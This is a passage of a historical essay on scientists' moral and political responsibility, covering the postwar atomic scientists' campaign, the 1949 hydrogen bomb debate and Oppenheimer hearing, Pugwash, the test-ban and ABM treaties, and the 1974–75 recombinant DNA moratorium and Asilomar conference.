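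They advise scientists to learn politics, since experts can do more good by shaping the political debate than by doing slightly more research. The atomic scientists were often bad at politics. George Kennan of the State Department found them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". In October 1945 Oppenheimer told Truman that he had blood on his own hands, and Truman, who called him a "cry-baby scientist", kept him at a distance afterwards. The scientists also failed to respond effectively to the spy stories and to Baruch's appointment.

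This is sensible advice, but the history gives it only limited support. With more political skill, the scientists might have kept Baruch's changes out of the American plan, but if Zaidi and Dafoe are right about Stalin, he would have rejected the better plan too. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against relying on the outcome of a single case.

### Did frightening people backfire?

The scientists tried to win support for international control largely by describing what atomic bombs would do to American cities. The chemist Harold Urey began an article in *Collier's* in January 1946: "I write this to frighten you. I'm a frightened man, myself." A Chicago radio programme described an attack after which the authorities closed the city and let nobody return. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one speaker to "scare them a little" and add some science.

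Paul Boyer, a historian of American culture, argues in *Fallout* (1998) that the scientists' appeals to fear helped produce the arms race they were meant to prevent. He first published the argument in the *Bulletin* in 1986, after hearing an antinuclear campaigner use similar methods. He thinks people learned how terrible the bomb was but did not learn to trust negotiation. When the Soviet Union also got a bomb, most of them concluded that more and bigger bombs would keep them safe. Some people worried about this at the time. Bohr wanted the campaign to say more about cooperation, and Lilienthal said in 1947 that fear "can never be depended upon to produce good".

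Boyer's strongest evidence comes from Rabinowitch, who had helped run the campaign. In January 1951 he wrote in the *Bulletin* that scientists had tried to frighten people into being rational but had frightened many into "abject fear or blind hatred". He thought they had left the public half-educated.

Boyer concedes that Soviet policy and anti-communist hysteria also weakened the movement. Those are large exceptions, and with a Soviet bomb and a war in Korea, Americans would probably have wanted more weapons whatever Urey had written. In polls from September 1945, before the campaign had properly begun, about 70 per cent already did not want to give other countries the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent expected it to get out soon. Boyer shows that the scientists spread fear and that support for more weapons followed, but he has no evidence that separates their influence from everything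 else that was frightening people.

His own book also includes an example of fear that worked. He writes in the introduction that alarm about radioactive fallout played a crucial part in winning the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Fear seems to work better when the people who are afraid can bring about the remedy. Governments could remove much of the fallout danger by stopping their own tests. In 1946 frightened Americans could demand international control, but they could not make Stalin accept it, while their own government could always build more bombs.

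### Known sin

Boyer accepted that scientists should speak but disliked how they did it. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, questioned whether scientists had any special responsibility. He had taught Oppenheimer and been a consultant to the Manhattan Project. In 1948 *Time* quoted him as saying, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, explains the reasoning behind the joke. Bridgman thought science was possible only if individuals were free to follow a question wherever it led. If scientists had to answer for the uses of their discoveries, somebody would have to decide which discoveries were safe, and scientists would lose that freedom. He thought society had to deal with the uses. He had worried since the 1930s that government money would bring government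 control, and the secrecy clauses of the McMahon Act suggest that he had reason to worry.

Bridgman's argument is strongest for basic research. When Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, he could not have known that it would lead to a bomb, so it would be absurd to hold him responsible for Hiroshima. The philosopher Heather Douglas replies that scientists, like everybody else, must avoid recklessness and negligence, which concern foreseeable harm. Her example is the physicists' check on whether the first test could ignite the atmosphere, which nobody thinks they should have left to society.

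Mahmoud Jalloh defends a narrower version, in which only the values of science count for a scientist *as a scientist*. That may protect the judgement of evidence from politics, but it is little help in judging the work at Los Alamos, where people were designing a weapon for a known customer. It also leaves scientists free to speak as citizens. Bridgman's objection is therefore a serious argument against holding back research but a much weaker one against warning people, since a warning leaves the decision with society, as he wanted.

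Writers often contrast Bridgman with Oppenheimer. The *Bulletin* printed an article by Bridgman in the same issue as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948), a lecture Oppenheimer had given at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1947. In it, he said that in "some sort of crude sense" the physicists "have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose". On the next page he says that a scientist's responsibility for the fruits of his work is very modest, has been ineffective in the past and will necessarily be so in future, though people usually quote the remark about sin as a call to take responsibility. At worst, he thought, this responsibility gave scientists an excuse to interfere in matters they had not troubled to understand. He believed their true responsibility was to the integrity of their science and to teaching what they had found. Oppenheimer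 felt guiltier than Bridgman but had come to much the same view of what scientists could do about the consequences of their work.

### What had changed by August 1949

The standard history of the campaign is *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) by Alice Kimball Smith, who had been an assistant editor of the *Bulletin*. Historians still rely on it for its account of the scientists' part in defeating the May-Johnson bill and their helplessness when Truman appointed Baruch. Her account stops in 1947. By then, according to Boyer, many of the activists were exhausted by speaking and writing and were drifting back to their work. That year Oppenheimer asked the American delegate to withdraw from the control talks.

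Later historians disagree about how much the scientists achieved. Wang stresses how quickly a few dozen unknown people became influential in Washington. Boyer says they achieved "practically nothing" beyond the 1946 Act, which he says created the "appearance" of civilian control. That seems too harsh on the Act, since civilians did hold the bombs for the rest of Truman's presidency. The scientists also deserve some credit for the American offer at the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe find that domestic pressure pushed Truman to commit to international control, though Bush and Conant had been recommending it from inside the government since 1944.

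None of this slowed the arms race. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949. Campaigning had also become riskier. In 1948 a congressional committee denounced the physicist Edward Condon as a weak link in atomic security, and the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard for his open letter to Stalin in the *Bulletin*.

When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, the scientists no longer had a mass movement to respond with. But the McMahon Act had created a General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, to advise the Atomic Energy Commission. That autumn the commission asked the committee whether the United States should now try to build a hydrogen bomb.

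## 1949 to 1972: the hydrogen bomb, the Oppenheimer hearing and arms control

Eight of the General Advisory Committee's nine members, including Fermi, Rabi and Conant, met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949. The committee reported that none of them was willing to endorse a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super" (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

In the same report, the members urged the commission to look into making more uranium and plutonium, to adapt bombs for the battlefield, and to press on with "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission explosion more efficient. The Super was the only nuclear weapon they opposed, according to Herbert York in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. York had been the first director of Livermore, the weapons laboratory that Teller lobbied for, so he was not an obvious ally of Oppenheimer's.

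### A weapon too big for any target

Deuterium, the Super's main fuel, is hard to ignite, so the committee thought the Super would almost certainly also need tritium, a heavier form of hydrogen that reactors make with spare neutrons. Each neutron used to make a tritium atom could instead have made a plutonium atom, which weighs about 80 times as much, so making a gram of tritium meant giving up roughly 80 grams of plutonium for ordinary bombs. Only a full test would show whether a design worked. Even so, the committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. York stresses this estimate because Oppenheimer's enemies later accused him of making the Super's prospects seem worse than they were.

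Once the fuel was alight, a designer could make the explosion bigger by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. The committee expected a Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb but to devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so

area ratio = (energy ratio)^(2/3)

which gives about 22 for a hundredfold increase in energy and 100 for a thousandfold increase. Most of the extra energy goes into places that the explosion would have destroyed anyway. The committee therefore could not say whether a Super would destroy more per dollar than several atomic bombs.

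The moral argument follows from these numbers. A Super was worth having only if it was enormous, and no military target covered hundreds of square miles, so its main use would be to kill the population of a large city and its surroundings.

All eight members agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong, but they attached two separate opinions. Conant wrote the majority opinion, which Oppenheimer and four others signed. They said that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide", that nobody should ever produce one, and that America could set an example by giving it up unconditionally. They argued that an American Super would not deter the Russians from building their own, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

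Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say so publicly and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Their commitment was more conditional, despite their harsher language. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that Fermi had reluctantly concluded that America would have to build the Super if the Soviet Union did.

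Unlike the Baruch plan, the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed did not depend on sending inspectors all over the Soviet Union. Nobody could develop a Super without testing it, and they thought other countries would very probably detect a test from outside. American aircraft had just detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting its airborne debris.

Galison and Bernstein show that most participants in the hydrogen bomb debate changed their minds, some more than once, although people often tell the story as a contest between Oppenheimer's conscience and Teller's ambition. Teller was the most consistent. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the Super during the war, then opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945. By early 1947 Fermi was urging it again, and Oppenheimer backed the commission's efforts until September 1949. Lawrence opposed the bomb on moral grounds in 1945 but lobbied vigorously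 for it in 1949.

### Would Stalin have held back too?

The atomic energy commissioners were divided, and in a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they conceded that they could not settle the question. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three senior advisers for a few minutes and asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead. The committee had wanted the government to declassify enough to explain publicly why America would not build the Super, but the government instead issued a short announcement that America would try to build it.

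Some scientists refused to take part. Bethe and eleven other physicists asked the government to promise never to use the bomb first. But Garwin (2006) recalled in *The Secret Hans* that by the summer of 1951 Bethe was at Los Alamos, helping to find out whether the bomb could work. That year Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way for a small fission explosion to ignite an almost unlimited amount of fusion fuel. The first test of their idea, in November 1952, released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT.

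According to York's chronology, the United States and the Soviet Union had both studied the hydrogen bomb seriously for years, and both began high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950. This does not support the popular view that America began the race. *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, an article by an American legislator in Scientific American, says the country "fired the starting gun" by developing hydrogen bombs instead of heeding Oppenheimer.

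York made a subtler case for the committee in 1975. He worked out how much danger would have resulted if the United States had given up the Super and the Soviet Union had not followed its example.

| First test of a true hydrogen bomb | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
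| Soviet Union | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In each of York's alternatives, a partly thermonuclear Soviet test in August 1953 sets off an American crash programme, with better computers than the real programme had in 1950. Meanwhile, the United States has a 500-kiloton fission bomb, more powerful than the Soviet device. York concluded that even in the worst case the nuclear balance would have held, because countries need years to go from one successful test to a useful stockpile.

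York expected a long Soviet delay without the 1952 American test, because the test had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design existed and its fallout may have contained clues. The second reason looks doubtful, because Andrei Sakharov, the leading Soviet designer, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to look for traces of the test, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

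Sakharov also thought that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and carried on regardless. David Holloway, the leading historian of Stalin's bomb, came to much the same conclusion. McGeorge Bundy, who became Kennedy's national security adviser, regretted that nobody in Washington had seriously tried asking the Soviets. Asking would have carried little risk, but Sakharov had worked on the Soviet programme, and his view is hard to dismiss.

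York argues that restraint was a safe bet even if Stalin did not agree to it, and that a small chance of delaying the bomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power was worth taking. He thought the odds were much less than even that the two leaders would then have dealt with it successfully. His argument is persuasive about weapons but less so about politics. If the Soviets had built a hydrogen bomb a few months before the United States, Americans might have been as frightened as they were by the *Sputnik* satellite in 1957, whatever the size of each side's stockpile.

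### The hearing

By 1953 Oppenheimer had powerful enemies, including Lewis Strauss, who had campaigned for the Super as a commissioner and now headed the Atomic Energy Commission. In November William Borden, former chief aide of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and in December the commission sent him a letter of charges written by Kenneth Nichols, the officer who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945.

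Nearly all of the charges were about Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s, whom the army had known about when it put him in charge of Los Alamos. The most damaging charge was about a conversation in the winter of 1942–43, when his friend Haakon Chevalier mentioned a way of passing information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to take part, but he was slow to report the conversation and then told security officers a false story about it. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and kept discouraging work on it after Truman decided to go ahead with it.

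The hearing began in April 1954 before a three-member board and lasted nearly four weeks. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, could read secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not, and the FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. Robb also questioned Oppenheimer about the 1949 report. According to TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer testified that the committee had made clear its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. Robb then asked whether he had signed a statement that a super bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer had to admit that he had.

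Teller testified that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June, a day before his consulting contract expired, the commission also voted against restoring it, by four to one. The majority cited his character and associations, and said it did not hold his advice on the hydrogen bomb against him. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair and broken the commission's own rules.

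Other advisers could see that their confidential advice might be used against them years later. But the government did not punish everybody who had opposed the Super. Rabi, who had signed the more strongly worded opinion, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee and went on advising Eisenhower. By some accounts, Conant lost the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences over his opposition to the bomb, but he became the American high commissioner in Germany. Dissent seems to have been most dangerous for a man with an awkward past and personal enemies. Many scientists had left-wing friends from the 1930s, however, so the warning applied to many besides Oppenheimer, and nobody knows how many objections they then kept to themselves.

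The hearing also hurt Oppenheimer's accusers. Many physicists shunned Teller for the rest of his life. When Eisenhower nominated Strauss as secretary of commerce, Robert Wilson and other scientists campaigned against him in retaliation, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Senate rejected him by three votes in 1959.

### Manifesto, conferences and petition

Some scientists now preferred to work outside government. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini, in the Pacific, spread radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos ten years earlier, worked out from Japanese measurements that much of the bomb's energy had come from a casing of ordinary uranium, and that the bomb had therefore produced far more radioactive fallout than the authorities had admitted.

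Rotblat helped the philosopher Bertrand Russell draft the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Einstein signed it in April 1955, a week before he died, and Russell released it in London on 9 July. Its eleven signatories included Joliot, who had refused to keep fission secret in 1939 and was now a communist, and Bridgman, who signed despite his doubts about scientists' special responsibility.

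The manifesto also called for a conference of scientists. In July 1957 the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 people to meet in Pugwash, the village in Nova Scotia where he was born. Seven came from the United States and three from the Soviet Union. Rabinowitch and Szilard attended. Pugwash conferences followed almost every year, with Rotblat as secretary-general. Participants spoke for themselves, and the sessions were closed to journalists. The Soviet delegates needed their government's approval to attend, which led some Americans to dismiss the meetings as propaganda. But it also meant that what the delegates heard could reach people in power.

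Linus Pauling, an American chemist who had also signed the manifesto, campaigned more publicly. In January 1958 he and his wife, Ava Helen, gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries. The signers argued that each test added radioactive material to the whole world's air and that even small doses did some harm. If fallout gave each person a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer, about 3,000 of the world's roughly three billion people would die. Teller replied that fallout was no more dangerous to a person than being an ounce overweight. Both could have been right, since a risk too small for anyone to notice can still kill thousands of people. The real scientific disagreement was over whether such small doses did any harm, which was uncertain.

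In 1960 a Senate subcommittee ordered Pauling to name the people who had collected signatures. Pauling, who had no security clearance to lose, refused and was not punished.

### The test ban of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999) the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that an international network of scientists had helped bring it about. In 1958 Western and Soviet experts had met in Geneva and designed a worldwide system of about 180 stations to detect tests. The superpowers then stopped testing for almost three years.

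The hardest problem was underground tests, because a small one produces seismic waves much like an earthquake's. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but Khrushchev thought they would be spies. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", as a partial substitute. That December Khrushchev offered to accept three on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. Kennedy's government wanted at least seven inspections, and the talks on a complete ban failed.

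The black boxes are good evidence that Pugwash could get an idea to the Soviet leader within months. But they were meant for a full test ban, and the treaty that the governments signed left out underground tests, so it needed no inspectors. Eisenhower had already suggested a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959. Scientists did not all help the case for a full ban, either. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavern, which made cheating look easier.

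Other causes were probably more important. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which wanted its own bomb, and both superpowers had just finished large series of tests. Public anger about fallout made it politically harder for governments to keep testing in the air, and scientists such as Pauling deserve real credit for that. The treaty's main effect was to greatly reduce fallout, the problem he had publicised. It did not stop underground testing, and the United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 tests underground after signing it.

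### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to destroy incoming warheads with interceptors, which in the 1960s carried nuclear warheads themselves. The attacker can counter it cheaply in several ways. In space there is no air to slow a light decoy balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If each of 100 missiles releases one warhead and nine balloons, the defence has to deal with 1,000 objects. If it waits until the atmosphere slows the balloons, it has less than a minute to act. The attacker can also set off a nuclear explosion high above the ground to blind the radar, or build more missiles, which was what worried the arms controllers.

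Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, argued in 1992 that a small community of American strategists and scientists worked out this reasoning around 1960, brought it into government under Kennedy, and then taught it to the Soviet Union. Evangelista gave more weight to the Soviet scientists, who had their own reasons for listening and had to persuade their leaders.

The timing gives them some support. Two Americans presented the argument against missile defences at a Pugwash conference in India early in 1964, but the Soviets received it coolly. According to Arms Control Wonk's *How arms control was invented*, the two governments did not discuss how missile defences affected offensive weapons until June 1967, when Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin saw nothing wrong with weapons that protected people. Yet five years later the two countries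 signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece.

Between 1967 and 1972, the Soviet defences around Moscow worked badly, and Soviet leaders did not want an expensive race against better American electronics. Sakharov recommended a halt to missile defences in July 1967. He had never been to a Pugwash meeting, so he seems to have reached this conclusion without learning it from Americans. The scientists probably explained to Soviet officials why a treaty made sense, while cost and technical failure gave the officials a reason to want one.

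In America, insiders at first had success in opposing missile defence. *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter in *Advice and Dissent* (1974) by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, credits science advisers and other officials with blocking two early systems, Nike-Zeus and Nike-X. Then in September 1967 Johnson's government announced Sentinel, a "thin" defence against China. The physicist Ralph Lapp called this a move to "deprive the Republicans of a defense issue". TIME explained that he could say so because he had cut his ties with government projects. Advisers who still had such ties were in a worse position. *Advice and Dissent* describes how officials publicly misrepresented confidential advice on the effectiveness of Sentinel and its successor.

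Scientists without access to classified information turned out to be very useful. Mack, a researcher at the University of Washington, used a map to find that at least seven of the first ten Sentinel sites were close to population centres. His congressman put the finding in the official record, and residents of several cities protested against having nuclear weapons in their suburbs. In March 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which moved the interceptors out to the missile fields. The Senate let Safeguard go ahead only because the vice president broke a tie.

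Von Hippel writes in Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* that this public opposition meant Nixon had to negotiate the treaty. This slightly oversimplifies, because the interceptors had been moved out of the suburbs three years earlier under Safeguard. But after such a close vote, Nixon could hardly expect Congress to fund a large national system, so he gave up little by agreeing not to build one.

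### Bethe and Garwin

The best-known scientific attack on Sentinel was an article by Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Garwin was an IBM physicist who had designed the 1952 hydrogen bomb test. The article explained the decoys and radar blackouts to ordinary readers and helped make both men models of the responsible insider. In *Hans in War and Peace*, Garwin and Gottfried (2005) describe Bethe as someone who first designed nuclear bombs and ultimately warned presidents and the public about them.

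Benjamin Wilson, a Harvard historian, disputes this picture in his book *Strange Stability*. In the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says the advisers who invented arms control "were not the independent thinkers we thought they were", because they represented weapons contractors and military laboratories and always argued for more research. Their central idea was "strategic stability", a condition in which neither side would strike first even in a crisis. Wilson argues that strategists called for protected missiles before they talked about stability, and often used the idea to justify policies they wanted for other reasons. If so, Adler's account is weakened, because it depends on the idea having shaped the policy.

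*Hans Bethe, Nuclear Model* (2018), a conference abstract from Harvard, says that Bethe urged restraint in public while working as a highly paid consultant, both to companies designing the missile defence and on ways to defeat it. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), a blog post about Wilson's book, recounts that the draft Bethe and Garwin submitted for their famous article supported the system, and that the magazine's editors turned it into an attack.

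The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published Wilson's criticism in January, although Bethe had long chaired its sponsors. It then printed four angry replies. The most detailed was *Responsibility in scholarship* by Barton Bernstein (2026), a fellow historian. He quotes a letter opposing Safeguard that Garwin sent to every US senator in July 1969. On its first page Garwin wrote, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard", which suggests he was not hiding his involvement. Bernstein also doubts that Garwin did any outside work for defence contractors after about 1952. He notes that government advisers, in a 1965 report that Wilson cites for its support of further work, warned early on that deploying a defence might be "to the long-term net disadvantage of the United States".

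Bernstein is convincing about Garwin but weaker on Bethe. He fairly asks why Wilson assumes that the money shaped Bethe's views, but he does not deny that contractors paid Bethe. Admitting to government work does not tell readers about a fee from a company with a stake in the outcome. Bernstein also argues that the printed article still left room for a light defence. If so, the two physicists had changed their position less than Wilson suggests. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because the government has closed Bethe's papers for security reasons.

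Wilson's earlier doctoral thesis, *Insiders and outsiders* (2014), was gentler. It described arms control experts who rallied with local residents and criticised the Pentagon before Congress while using their connections in the White House. That sounds more like using every route they had than like hypocrisy. Bethe and Garwin were also worth listening to on decoys partly because they had worked on such weapons.

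If Adler and Evangelista are right, insiders can achieve a lot when they have a workable proposal ready and their leaders begin to want one. Wilson's history suggests that they will mostly propose what their institutions will accept. The 1949 committee advised against developing the hydrogen bomb at all, and was overruled. In the 1960s advisers more often opposed deploying a weapon while supporting research on it, and they prevailed several times. But research alone could keep the arms race going. Von Hippel, who defends Bethe and Garwin, writes that fear of future missile defences led to missiles with several warheads each, and the 1972 agreements did not limit those. Evangelista (2026) recounts in *Dr Strangelove Lives On* that the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal called arms control talks a "game of disarmament", and that by the early 1980s peace movements were echoing her charge that the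 talks merely codified the arms race. According to Lemarchand (2010), in *Ciencia para la paz y en beneficio de la humanidad*, the number of warheads in the world peaked at 70,586 in 1986.

Scientific advisers also kept their inside access only as long as the president wanted them to have it. While Garwin sat on the president's science advisory committee, he publicly opposed both Safeguard and a supersonic airliner that Nixon supported. Nixon disbanded the committee in 1973.

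## Since 1974: biologists who paused their own research

The physicists who argued for arms control in the 1960s mostly wanted to limit weapons, not research. In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop doing certain experiments, even though nobody had yet been hurt. Members of the group wanted to do some of these experiments themselves.

### Cutting and joining DNA

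DNA stores genetic information as a sequence of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, on two strands. A on one strand pairs with T on the other, and C pairs with G. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. They cut the pieces with restriction enzymes, bacterial proteins that each recognise a particular short sequence.

In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's San Francisco laboratory isolated EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA at the sequence GAATTC. A given six-letter sequence turns up by chance about once every 4,096 (4⁶) letters, so EcoRI cuts the DNA of a small virus in only one or two places. It cuts the two strands at slightly different points, leaving short loose ends that read AATT. Any two of these ends can stick together, even if one comes from a toad and the other from a bacterium. In 1973 Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used the enzyme to join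 two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. They put the joined plasmid into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied it each time they divided.

The worry had begun two years earlier with a different experiment. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York in June 1971. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists, and that autumn he postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*.

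Pollack called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. The Center for Genetics and Society explains that he was comparing it with the time before the bomb, and with the soul-searching that led many scientists to accept responsibility afterwards. He wanted biologists to do their soul-searching beforehand. Robert Sinsheimer, the head of biology at Caltech, used similar language without mentioning the physicists, saying in Time's *DOOMSDAY* that biologists had become "the custodians of great and terrible power". Mertz said in Distillations that she did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people". Berg later joined the board of the *Bulletin* (Bush, 2010).

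### The Berg letter

When Boyer described his work at a conference in June 1973, somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead the study. He and six others met for a day in April 1974. As Berg remembered it, Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University said that if they had any guts at all, they would tell people not to do these experiments.

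They did so in July, in Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter usually called the Berg letter. Its eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, in forms that did not already occur in nature;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

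*E. coli* can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so the signatories feared that new DNA might spread in unpredictable ways. Because there were hardly any data, they admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

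Cohen had not been at the April meeting, and when he heard that no other plasmid specialist had attended, he feared for his field and threatened to write a separate letter. Berg invited first Cohen and then Boyer, the inventors of the technique, to sign the letter calling for its restriction, and both did.

Some laboratories stopped their experiments. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama told colleagues in a 16-page memorandum that he would give up plasmid experiments already under way. Berg's *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both report that scientists observed the moratorium universally. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this claim rests largely on the scientists' word, though a breach would have been difficult to publish in such a competitive field. The Library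 also calls the moratorium the first in the history of science, which is probably fair because the physicists' agreement of 1940 had delayed papers while the experiments continued.

### Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, 60 of them from 12 countries outside the United States. Almost all were molecular biologists, and Berg had chosen the final list. Sixteen journalists attended after promising to publish nothing until the end. (Time counted 134 scientists and 18 reporters.)

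The participants needed a way to restart work whose dangers they could not measure. They settled on matching the strictness of the precautions to the best guess about the risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels, each adding to the one before:

| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
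| Minimal | Hazards well understood and probably very small | No eating or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that seem unlikely to be more harmful or harder to treat | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; laboratory staff only |
| Moderate | A real chance of causing disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; air pressure that keeps germs in; weakened bacteria |
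| High | Possibly severe harm to staff or the public | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of exhaust air and waste |

Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchanged genes in nature needed only minimal containment. Scientists could work on most DNA from cold-blooded animals at the low level. Random pieces of DNA from mammals or birds needed the moderate level because they might carry viruses that infect people. The participants continued to defer experiments with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs, as well as batches of more than ten litres that might make something harmful.

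The best new idea at the meeting was to use weakened bacteria. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, argued for strains and plasmids that could not survive outside a laboratory. Such strains multiply the protection that walls and filters give. If one bacterium in a million escapes, and one in a million of those can survive outside, only one in a trillion will escape and survive.

The scientists also had selfish reasons to agree. On the third evening, lawyers described how an infected technician might sue and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up controlling the rules. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, recalled in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that they had warned the researchers to take the lead or less sympathetic people "would step in". The organisers stayed up all night writing a statement. Just before lunch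 the next day, Berg called for a show of hands, and only four or five people voted against it. They included two signers of the Berg letter: James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, and Cohen, who protested that he had not seen the final wording.

### From a show of hands to federal rules

A new NIH committee met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for every laboratory that received federal money. Formal guidelines followed in 1976, and scientists who ignored them risked losing their grants as well as the respect of their colleagues.

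Berg later wrote that the scientists' greatest achievement was gaining the public's trust. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH from 1975 to 1981 and had to defend the guidelines, remembered "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety". Towns held hearings on whether to allow the research, members of Congress drafted bills, and opponents went to court to stop it. Berg is right that Congress never passed a restrictive law, but Fredrickson's account makes it hard to believe that Asilomar settled the matter for people who did not attend.

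The rules changed as knowledge improved, as the participants had intended. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. NIH substantially relaxed the restrictions from the end of 1978, though parts of them remain. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Fredrickson thought this record should not count when judging the 1975 decision, and he has a point, because nobody at Asilomar could have known it. By the same reasoning, the record is not evidence that the precautions were needed.

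### What the meeting left out

Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The organisers handed out copies of the letter, but the participants never formally discussed it. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later criticised how the organisers chose participants and limited the subject. He argued that the organisers could have asked health, environmental and workers' organisations to suggest people, though he admitted that they might then have lost control of the agenda.

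Even on safety, the participants lacked some of the expertise they needed. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with the germs that cause them. The panel sheepishly admitted that it had too little, and Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad".

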